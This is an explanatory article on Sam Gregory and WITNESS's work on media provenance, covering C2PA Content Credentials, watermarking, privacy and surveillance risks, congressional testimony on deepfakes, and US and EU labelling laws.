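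Gregory was concerned about "forced inclusion" as well as exclusion, and it is hard to solve both. If phone makers build provenance into every camera, fewer people will be shut out for lack of the right app, but refusing to use it will be harder and look more suspicious. His answer is to involve the people at risk from the start and keep the tools optional. Their involvement can improve the design, but audiences can still draw conclusions about people who opt out.

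### One photograph, step by step

C2PA, formed in 2021, is a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its standard defines a signed record, called a manifest, that is embedded in a file. These records are known publicly as Content Credentials. For example, when a photojournalist photographs a protest, a camera that supports the standard can attach a manifest to the picture.

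1. **Capture.** The camera writes a set of statements, such as the time, the location and its model. It calculates a hash of the image and a hash of each statement, lists them, signs the list and saves everything in the file.
2. **Edit.** She crops the picture on her computer. The image no longer matches the camera's hash, so the editing software adds a second manifest with a new hash, a description of the crop and a link to the first manifest. The software signs this one with its own key.
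3. **Redaction.** The location would show whose balcony she stood on, so her editor removes it. The camera's signature remains valid, because it covers a hash of the location and not the location itself. A new manifest records that somebody removed a statement.
4. **Upload.** A social network compresses the picture and discards the embedded data. Viewers now see an image that looks as if it never had a record. If the newspaper also stored the manifest online and put a hidden watermark in the picture, software may be able to reconnect the two.

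Anyone who receives the picture before step 4 can check it. Their software recalculates the hashes and verifies the signatures. If everything matches, the holder of a particular key signed this record and nobody has changed the record or the picture since.

That doesn't prove that the protest was real, that the camera wasn't pointing at a screen or that the caption is honest. It doesn't identify the photographer either. C2PA changed its rules in version 2.0 so that the signer is a device or software, not a person. A person's identity is optional and can be a pseudonym.

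Gregory told the House committee in 2023 that provenance "does not prove truth". He said a foreign state broadcaster could attach flawless credentials to unreliable journalism, while a citizen journalist with honest footage might have none for reasons of safety or access. He warned against an "implied truth" effect for media with credentials and an "implied falsehood" effect for media without them.

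### Gregory's part in the standard

WITNESS joined C2PA at the start. Gregory co-chaired C2PA's Threats and Harms Taskforce, which looks for security weaknesses in the standard and for ways people could misuse it. WITNESS led the work on misuse.

The harms assessment listed 38 potential harms in four groups: denial of important services, violations of human rights, damage to social and democratic structures, and physical or psychological harm. According to *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025), the assessment proposed actions for each harm, some for the technical specification and others for guidance or outside bodies. WITNESS also held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok.

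Some of the harms are economic. According to C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment*, buyers might pay more for pictures with credentials, which would disadvantage small media outlets that lack the tools or can't always use them safely. People who make a business of copyright claims could also search the records for targets.

Gregory's influence is easiest to see in the principles and optional features. The Content Authenticity Initiative's 2020 white paper, an early basis for C2PA, treated human rights activists as one of three main groups of users and emphasized their need for anonymity and redaction. WITNESS also helped write C2PA's guiding principles, which cover privacy and misuse, so its staff could later cite these agreed rules when objecting to a feature.

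He had less influence over what companies do with the standard. Much of the advice on privacy is in guidance that companies are free to ignore. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory wrote that it was too early to tell whether the assessment would change much when it conflicted with commercial interests. They acknowledged that companies could cite such documents to suggest they had already dealt with human rights. WITNESS has therefore asked for an independent body that could recommend withdrawing a product's certificate if it follows the technical rules but harms people.

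### Labels, watermarks and signed records

Signed metadata is one of three common ways to mark media. Gregory compared them in his testimony.

| Method | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Viewers see words or a symbol, such as "Made with AI" | Anyone can crop or erase it; it doesn't explain what the AI did; some viewers can't read or interpret it |
| Hidden watermark | Software changes the image or sound slightly, in a pattern that a matching detector can find | One company's detector may miss another company's mark; people who run open-source generators can remove the code that adds it |
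| Signed metadata | The file carries a signed history of its capture and edits | Platforms and apps can strip it; it may contain personal data |

Gregory wants AI content to carry both signed metadata and a visible or hidden mark, because the two fail in different circumstances. A hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, can survive cropping and compression that would destroy metadata, but it usually reveals little beyond which company's AI was involved. Metadata can give more detail, for example that a photographer used AI only to remove a lamp post. Visible labels suit a few situations where viewers need to know at once, such as election advertising.

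The combination does not cover people who set out to deceive. Gregory cited an estimate that people had made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories, where a user can delete the line of code that adds a watermark. He called Meta's Stable Signature promising because it builds the watermark into the model. A person can still choose a model without a built-in watermark.

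He also insists that a mark for AI should not mean "false", since most synthetic media is harmless. People could easily make that mistake with text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic's detector may flag a person's own writing even if its model Claude only proofread or translated it. Heavy rewriting can also make the mark undetectable. The detector could therefore flag a student who only asked for a spelling check and miss one who heavily rewrote a generated essay.

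### The three criteria

Gregory gave Congress three tests for any system of provenance:

- **It should protect privacy.** The record should explain how somebody made a piece of media, without saying who. Gregory compared this to social networks' "real name" rules, which put survivors of domestic violence at risk.
- **It should be optional for media made without AI.** He accepted that the law could require disclosure of AI content in certain very specific cases, but he wanted people with ordinary cameras always to have a choice.
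- **Authoritarian governments should not find it easy to exploit.** He feared that they would use the records to collect personal information and suppress speech.

The privacy test is simplest for a picture that an AI system makes from scratch, because the record only needs to identify the system. When someone edits a real photograph with AI, the history may also include the camera, the place and the time. Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi (2026), three engineers at Meta, draw a similar distinction in *Provenance Without Surveillance*. They call provenance "inherently dual-use", because the metadata that makes media more transparent can also expose a person's identity or device.

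In January 2026, WITNESS applied the test to the European Union's draft rules on marking AI content. WITNESS (2026) asked that any strictly necessary user data be kept to a minimum and protected under existing data law.

### Do viewers see the data?

Photoshop and some Nikon, Leica and Sony cameras can now attach C2PA records, and Google and Meta add hidden watermarks on a large scale. The system is weakest when media is uploaded to a platform. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted a Sora video with Content Credentials on eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. Testing one video at one time can't show how often each platform fails, but this was an easy case because OpenAI had attached the data correctly and nobody had tried to remove it.

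Platforms have also not combined the methods as Gregory proposed. Those that display C2PA information are not known to compare it with the results of watermark detectors. A picture could have both a valid signed record of ordinary edits and an AI generator's watermark, and the platform would not detect the contradiction.

Better display would help, but viewers can ignore a label, as many did with the AI video of a protester confessing to violence. Viewers may also distrust files that have no label, a problem Ivens and Gregory predicted in 2019. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a September 2025 report by the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, warns that missing C2PA data can itself lower trust in a file. As long as platforms strip the data, even people who used the tools would face that suspicion.

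### Can people trust the signatures?

Some critics doubt that the records are reliable even when platforms preserve them. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, argue that C2PA's specifications fall short and that people should not yet rely on them for journalism or legal evidence. Fortune's *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025) argues that little prevents a dishonest person from attaching credentials in a misleading way.

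C2PA partly addresses this with a conformance programme, which certifies products that meet its requirements. This should keep out some careless or dishonest products. It can't fix a flaw in the specification, and a certified camera can still photograph a staged scene.

This criticism applies less to Gregory's position than to the claims of companies that once advertised "a truth layer for video". He has said since 2020 that provenance should be "a signal" of authenticity and not "the signal". But if the critics are right, human rights investigators, who are among the people he most wanted provenance to help, should not yet rely on it in court.

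### The surveillance risk

WITNESS published its own warning, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, in July 2026, while Gregory was still executive director. Jacobo Castellanos, his co-author on the 2025 paper, was the lead author. The report uses seven fictional scenarios to show how the standard could expose people through government misuse, control over the system's architecture or badly designed products. About thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026).

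In one scenario, a documentary film-maker uses C2PA software because her foreign distributors require it. She gave her name when she installed it, and by default the software adds her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off, but the setting is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

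This software fails Gregory's privacy test, although the C2PA standard doesn't require a name. The case also shows a gap in his second test. The film-maker's use of the software was formally voluntary because no law required it, but she would have lost her distributors if she had refused.

Provenance systems can also put people at risk without naming them. A government could collect the times, places and device details from a photographer's published work to map her movements. Checking a picture can also expose the viewer, because some software contacts an outside server, which may log the viewer's internet address and the image they checked.

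The scenarios describe what could happen, and WITNESS doesn't present them as real cases of C2PA data leading to an arrest. They are still useful to designers, who could fix the film-maker's problem by omitting her name unless she chose to add it.

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, discussed the report there in August 2026 in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. He argued that laws requiring marks on AI content would spread C2PA tools to people who don't use AI, and that governments could then easily add identity requirements. The standard as written would not prevent a state from making journalists register before their work could carry credentials.

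Masnick's argument is strongest against governments that require identity or C2PA itself, and weaker against a rule that only requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce. He uses "watermarking" for both hidden marks and signed metadata, but a hidden mark that shows only that AI was used need not identify anyone, and ordinary camera footage wouldn't have one. Masnick accepts that watermarks can be very useful and that WITNESS supports transparency about AI. He disagrees with Gregory mostly about how likely lawmakers are to write rules that meet the three criteria.

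*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes technical responses to the privacy objection, ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. A photographer could prove that she works for a news agency, but even the agency could not tell which of its photographers signed the picture, so no government could force it to name her.

These methods would protect the film-maker, but they would do less for a human rights group in another of WITNESS's scenarios. The group removes all names from its war footage, but the files still carry the signature of an unusual tool. The group has used this tool openly elsewhere, and few others in the region use it, so a hostile government can work out who shot the footage. The group would be safer if many more people used the tool. But wider use would also increase the pressure Gregory has warned about since 2019, because the more people attach proof to their videos,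 the more suspicious a video without it will seem.

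## What does he ask of companies, lawmakers and courts?

Viewers can see a signed record only if the AI tool attaches one and the platform doesn't strip it out. The "pipeline of responsibility" from Gregory's TED talk is meant to ensure that both happen.

### The five groups

Gregory listed the groups in his testimony to a September 2023 hearing, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The testimony and his later written answers to senators suggest what each could do:

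- Developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products run, can document them, test them before release and build watermarks into them.
- Companies that sell generative AI tools can mark what the tools produce, in a format that other companies' software can read.
- People who make synthetic media can disclose how they used AI, without having to give their names.
- Publishers and platforms can preserve this information and show it to their audiences.
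- People who watch or listen can consult it when they have doubts.

Gregory asks the least of viewers because he thinks they would fail at a heavier duty. He discourages tips for spotting AI images, such as looking for distorted hands, and calls these errors "temporary failings of a process". He also cited research showing that people can't reliably recognise AI-made faces, and that they miss face swaps while believing they can spot them. That overconfidence could make the tips harmful, since someone who has checked the hands may trust a fake more than someone who never looked.

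Gregory told senators that open-source models let outside researchers look for bias and let communities adapt the models to their own needs. But people can also remove the watermark, or retrain a model to make sexual images. He suggested that lawmakers consider having watermarks built in earlier, in the model or its training data, and requiring open-source developers to keep them.

David Doermann, a computer scientist who once managed research at the US defence agency DARPA, told a House hearing that November that people already willing to make abusive fakes will not obey a rule to label them. The pipeline can reduce the number of unmarked fakes from mainstream products, but it won't stop a determined person from making them on a laptop. Gregory also didn't say who should be liable when several companies share a duty and each blames the next.

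### The Partnership on AI framework

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, media outlets and campaign groups, divided up the same duties in February 2023. Its Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media has one section for builders of technology and infrastructure, one for creators, and one for distributors and publishers, but none for viewers. "Builders" covers both model developers and companies that sell tools.

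The framework separates "direct" disclosure, which people can see or hear, from "indirect" disclosure, which software reads. WITNESS helped develop it and was one of its first ten supporters, along with Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok and others. Gregory recommended its division of duties to both congressional committees, but he did not credit WITNESS with any particular passage.

The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. Gregory asked the Senate to go beyond voluntary measures.

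### The Senate hearing

The hearing on 12 September 2023 was about transparency in AI generally, from chatbots to loan decisions. John Hickenlooper chaired the Commerce subcommittee that held it. The other witnesses were an academic and the representatives of two technology trade groups. Gregory asked Congress to:

- consult the communities AI affects before deciding on rules;
- promote a standard way to disclose AI content, while keeping provenance optional for other media;
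- keep personal data out of provenance systems by default;
- pass a comprehensive privacy law, with a way for people to opt out of AI training data;
- fund detection research, and tools that show the public where media came from.

Senator Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bill against deceptive AI content in political advertising. Gregory told her that elections were a good place to start with visible labels and metadata, as long as the law protected satire. Senator Maria Cantwell asked who should be in charge of the federal response to deepfakes. Gregory praised the Federal Trade Commission's work for consumers but said he was not well placed to identify gaps in legislation.

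Senator Brian Schatz asked in writing whether people have a right to know when they are viewing AI content. Gregory said they do when AI made a substantial part of it, particularly where a reasonable person would not expect AI. But he warned that partial uses, such as a dyslexic person using AI to make a text clearer, are hard to explain. In another answer he advised against a blanket disclosure rule for AI images and sound. His reasonable-person test is sensible but may not last, because a reasonable person will expect AI in more places over time.

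### The House hearing

The hearing on 8 November 2023, before a House Oversight subcommittee chaired by Nancy Mace, was only about deepfakes. Mace began by describing a New Jersey high school where boys had circulated AI-made sexual images of their classmates.

Gregory reordered his recommendations for this audience. Laws against sexual deepfakes, which had not been on his Senate list, now came first. Provenance and detection followed, with the pipeline and a privacy law as supporting measures. He told the members that provenance and detection matter less for sexual deepfakes, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the image is real.

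When Mace asked how to protect women and girls, Gregory said the United States had a patchwork of state laws and no federal one. He wanted federal law on "revenge porn" to cover synthetic images, and clearer liability for individuals. He also wanted search engines to act, since anyone could find deepfakes of a public figure by typing that person's name and the word "deepfakes".

Tim Burchett asked whether AI-generated sexual images of children should be illegal even if the child is not real, and all four witnesses said yes. Gregory added that investigators needed tools to sort through the growing volume of such images.

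When Eric Burlison asked how to authenticate media without creating a surveillance state, Gregory answered with his privacy test. For example, a record might state that an AI tool altered part of a video without naming the political satirist responsible.

### Rights or risks?

A risk-based law sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are and puts the strictest duties on the most dangerous. Both trade-group witnesses at the Senate hearing favoured some version of this approach. Gregory argued that it works badly for synthetic media because the danger depends on the context and on who is affected. A crude fake that would do little harm to a film star might lead to an attack on a local activist. He also warned that risk-based rules leave much of the responsibility to companies, and that the resulting gaps could hurt the people already most at risk.

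He wanted the law to start from people's rights, such as privacy and free expression, which apply whether or not a regulator considers a product dangerous. His clearest example is training data. When Senator Peter Welch asked about letting people opt out, Gregory replied that companies should train on personal data only if the person opts in. This went further than the opt-out in his testimony.

Gregory asked for a rights-based approach in addition to a risk-based one, so lawmakers would not have to choose between them. But rights can conflict, such as a politician's right to control the use of her likeness and a comedian's freedom to mock her. A statute would need a rule for such cases, and Gregory mostly left that rule to consultation.

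Two think-tank analysts set out opposing views in statements printed in the Senate record, though neither was replying to Gregory. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, wanted regulators to judge AI by its results and use existing law first, including product recalls and rules against deceptive practices. He argued that compulsory audits would delay systems that developers update every week, and that no one can measure the correct amount of privacy or safety. He also feared that officials would use audits to meddle with speech.

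Thierer's point about delay is a serious objection to the pre-release tests, outside audits and human rights assessments that Gregory wants for foundation models. It is much weaker against marking AI content, because a tool can add a mark automatically, without an official's approval. Existing law had also failed victims of sexual deepfakes. As Mace pointed out in November, the federal law that let people sue over intimate images was written for real images.

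Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argued that AI should not face stricter standards than people do. A fake review deceives customers whether a person or a machine wrote it. She opposed compulsory AI labels, which could defeat the purpose of a tool that drafts emails. She wanted the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support provenance for all kinds of content.

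This is close to Gregory's view, since he also finds "AI or not" labels too crude. But Omaar's examples of useful metadata included the author and the location, details that could endanger a witness.

### What became of the proposals

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to work on standards for provenance, watermarks and detection. Gregory welcomed that work at the House hearing nine days later. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but by then NIST, which is part of the department, had published a technical report on reducing the risks of synthetic content.

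In May 2025, WITNESS staff responded to a NIST project to write early drafts of AI standards. In *Response to NIST's AI Standards "Zero Drafts" Pilot Project* (2025), they asked NIST to build WITNESS's TRIED checklist into standards for detectors, set minimum requirements based on real-world conditions, and make fairness audits a condition of compliance. These changes would make detection equity, until then a campaign demand, a requirement that suppliers could fail to meet. However, NIST standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

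The table compares the main measures with what Gregory asked for.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Demands it meets | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Federal work on provenance and detection | No longer in force |
| NIST's report on synthetic content | Published in November 2024 | Technical guidance on both | Not binding |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Criminal offences since May 2025; platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours since May 2026 | A federal law on sexual deepfakes | The removal duty is aimed at sites that host users' posts, not search engines |
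| California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by AB 853 | Duties for large AI providers from August 2026, for platforms from January 2027 and for camera makers from January 2028 | Duties at several points in the pipeline | New cameras will record provenance by default |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | In force since August 2026, with a later date for some marking | Marks on AI output; disclosure of deepfakes; special treatment for satire | Does not cover private individuals acting in a personal capacity |

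California comes closest to the pipeline Gregory wants. Under AB 853, signed in October 2025, large platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly remove it. Sites that host AI models must not knowingly offer models that don't add the required disclosures. The hosting rule addresses part of the open-source problem Gregory raises, but it can't affect copies people have already downloaded.

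The camera rule conflicts with his demand that provenance for non-AI media always be opt-in. Makers must give users a choice, but new devices will record details such as their model and the time unless the owner turns this off. The law doesn't require the owner's name, but a protester would still depend on a setting she may not know about, much like the film-maker in WITNESS's surveillance scenario.

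Article 50 divides the duties between "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them professionally. Providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic output. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For obviously satirical or artistic work, deployers can disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The rules do not require anyone to attach provenance to ordinary camera footage, so they fit Gregory's opt-in test better than California's law does.

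Reports differ on when the marking duty began. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) and Constantin's *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026) both give 2 August 2026 for the transparency rules, but BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December. This is probably because the EU allowed extra time for systems already on the market in August.

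The code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, explains how companies can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Some companies have already acted. In August, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text written by its model Claude.

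These laws overlap with Gregory's proposals, but that doesn't show he caused them. Many other groups wanted similar rules, and the EU had drafted its disclosure duties before he testified. His profile at the University of Colorado's Visual Evidence Lab credits his work with shaping policy on deepfakes but doesn't mention a specific law.

### Likeness and satire

Gregory told the House committee that deepfakes force lawmakers to think about "likeness" rights, meaning a person's control over the use of their face and voice. He wanted protection from commercial and personal abuse. Advertisers had already used fake versions of the actor Tom Hanks and other celebrities. He also wanted strong protection for speech, including satire.

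An exchange at the same hearing showed how hard it is to separate the two. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, imagined a cartoonist using AI to show a politician as the emperor with no clothes, and asked when such a picture would become pornography. Spencer Overton, a law professor, agreed that satire needs protection but said that sexual fakes of women in politics are a problem even when they are satirical. Gregory did not take part, and his written recommendation does not resolve Connolly's question.

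American likeness law is still mostly state law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices as well as their images, with exceptions for uses such as news, criticism and parody. The NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar federal right.

Laws of this kind suit performers, who can license their voices and afford lawyers. A schoolgirl whose classmates have made a fake nude of her isn't losing licence fees. She probably needs the picture removed quickly more than she needs a right to sue, so the Take It Down Act is more useful to her.

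### Video evidence in courts

Gregory's main concern about courts is the cost of technical proof, which he and Ivens raised in 2019. WITNESS has long trained activists to film in ways that help lawyers use the footage, and Gregory sits on the advisory board of the Visual Evidence Lab.

Under current US federal rules, a party who offers a video needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that the video is what the party claims. A witness who was there can often provide that. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has considered two changes, neither of which was in force in late 2026.

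Draft Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to some AI-generated evidence, such as a computer analysis that a party presents without an expert. The committee took public comments on it until February 2026. The rule would do little about deepfakes, because it covers material that everyone agrees a machine produced.

Draft Rule 901(c), which the committee kept in reserve, is closer to Gregory's concerns. Someone who claimed a video was an AI fake would first have to give the court evidence. The party offering the video would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic.

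The first step would help against the liar's dividend, because a police force could not have a recording excluded just by saying that deepfakes exist. The second could hurt the people Gregory worries about, because a force that could afford an expert might raise enough doubt to trigger the higher standard, and a bereaved family might then need an expert of its own.

### A "right to reality"

In November 2026, three months after Gregory left, two WITNESS staff members asked whether human rights law protects people's shared ability to establish what happened. Castellanos and Santos (2026), in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, argued that existing rights to information, privacy and freedom of thought cover much of this ground. But those rights mostly protect individuals, and it is hard to use them against a gradual loss of trust that has no single victim or culprit. They proposed five things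 to protect:

- knowing how media was made, and having the skills to interpret that information;
- being believed, so that people do not dismiss authentic evidence as fake;
- not being impersonated;
- not being deceived on a large scale, for example by AI accounts that simulate public agreement;
- having a say in how authenticity systems are run.

Much of this continues Gregory's work. Castellanos and Santos keep his privacy test and oppose new burdens of proof on the people least able to meet them. They also reject any right to "the truth" and any power for governments or companies to define what is real. This limit matters most under governments with "hoax" laws like those discussed at the Malaysian workshop.

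The right to be believed is the hardest to turn into law. No court can promise to believe a witness, and some people who offer false videos are sincere. A narrower duty could work, requiring courts and public bodies to have a reason before they reject a recording as AI-made. The first step of draft Rule 901(c) would do something similar. Castellanos and Santos themselves favour reasonable steps, such as due diligence and transparency, over guaranteed results.

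They did not insist on a new right, and accepted that adding one could dilute existing rights. The idea could instead become guidance on what existing rights require. WITNESS discussed the idea that month with governments, journalists and researchers at a UN Human Rights Office summit, and plans to lead a study of where current human rights law falls short.
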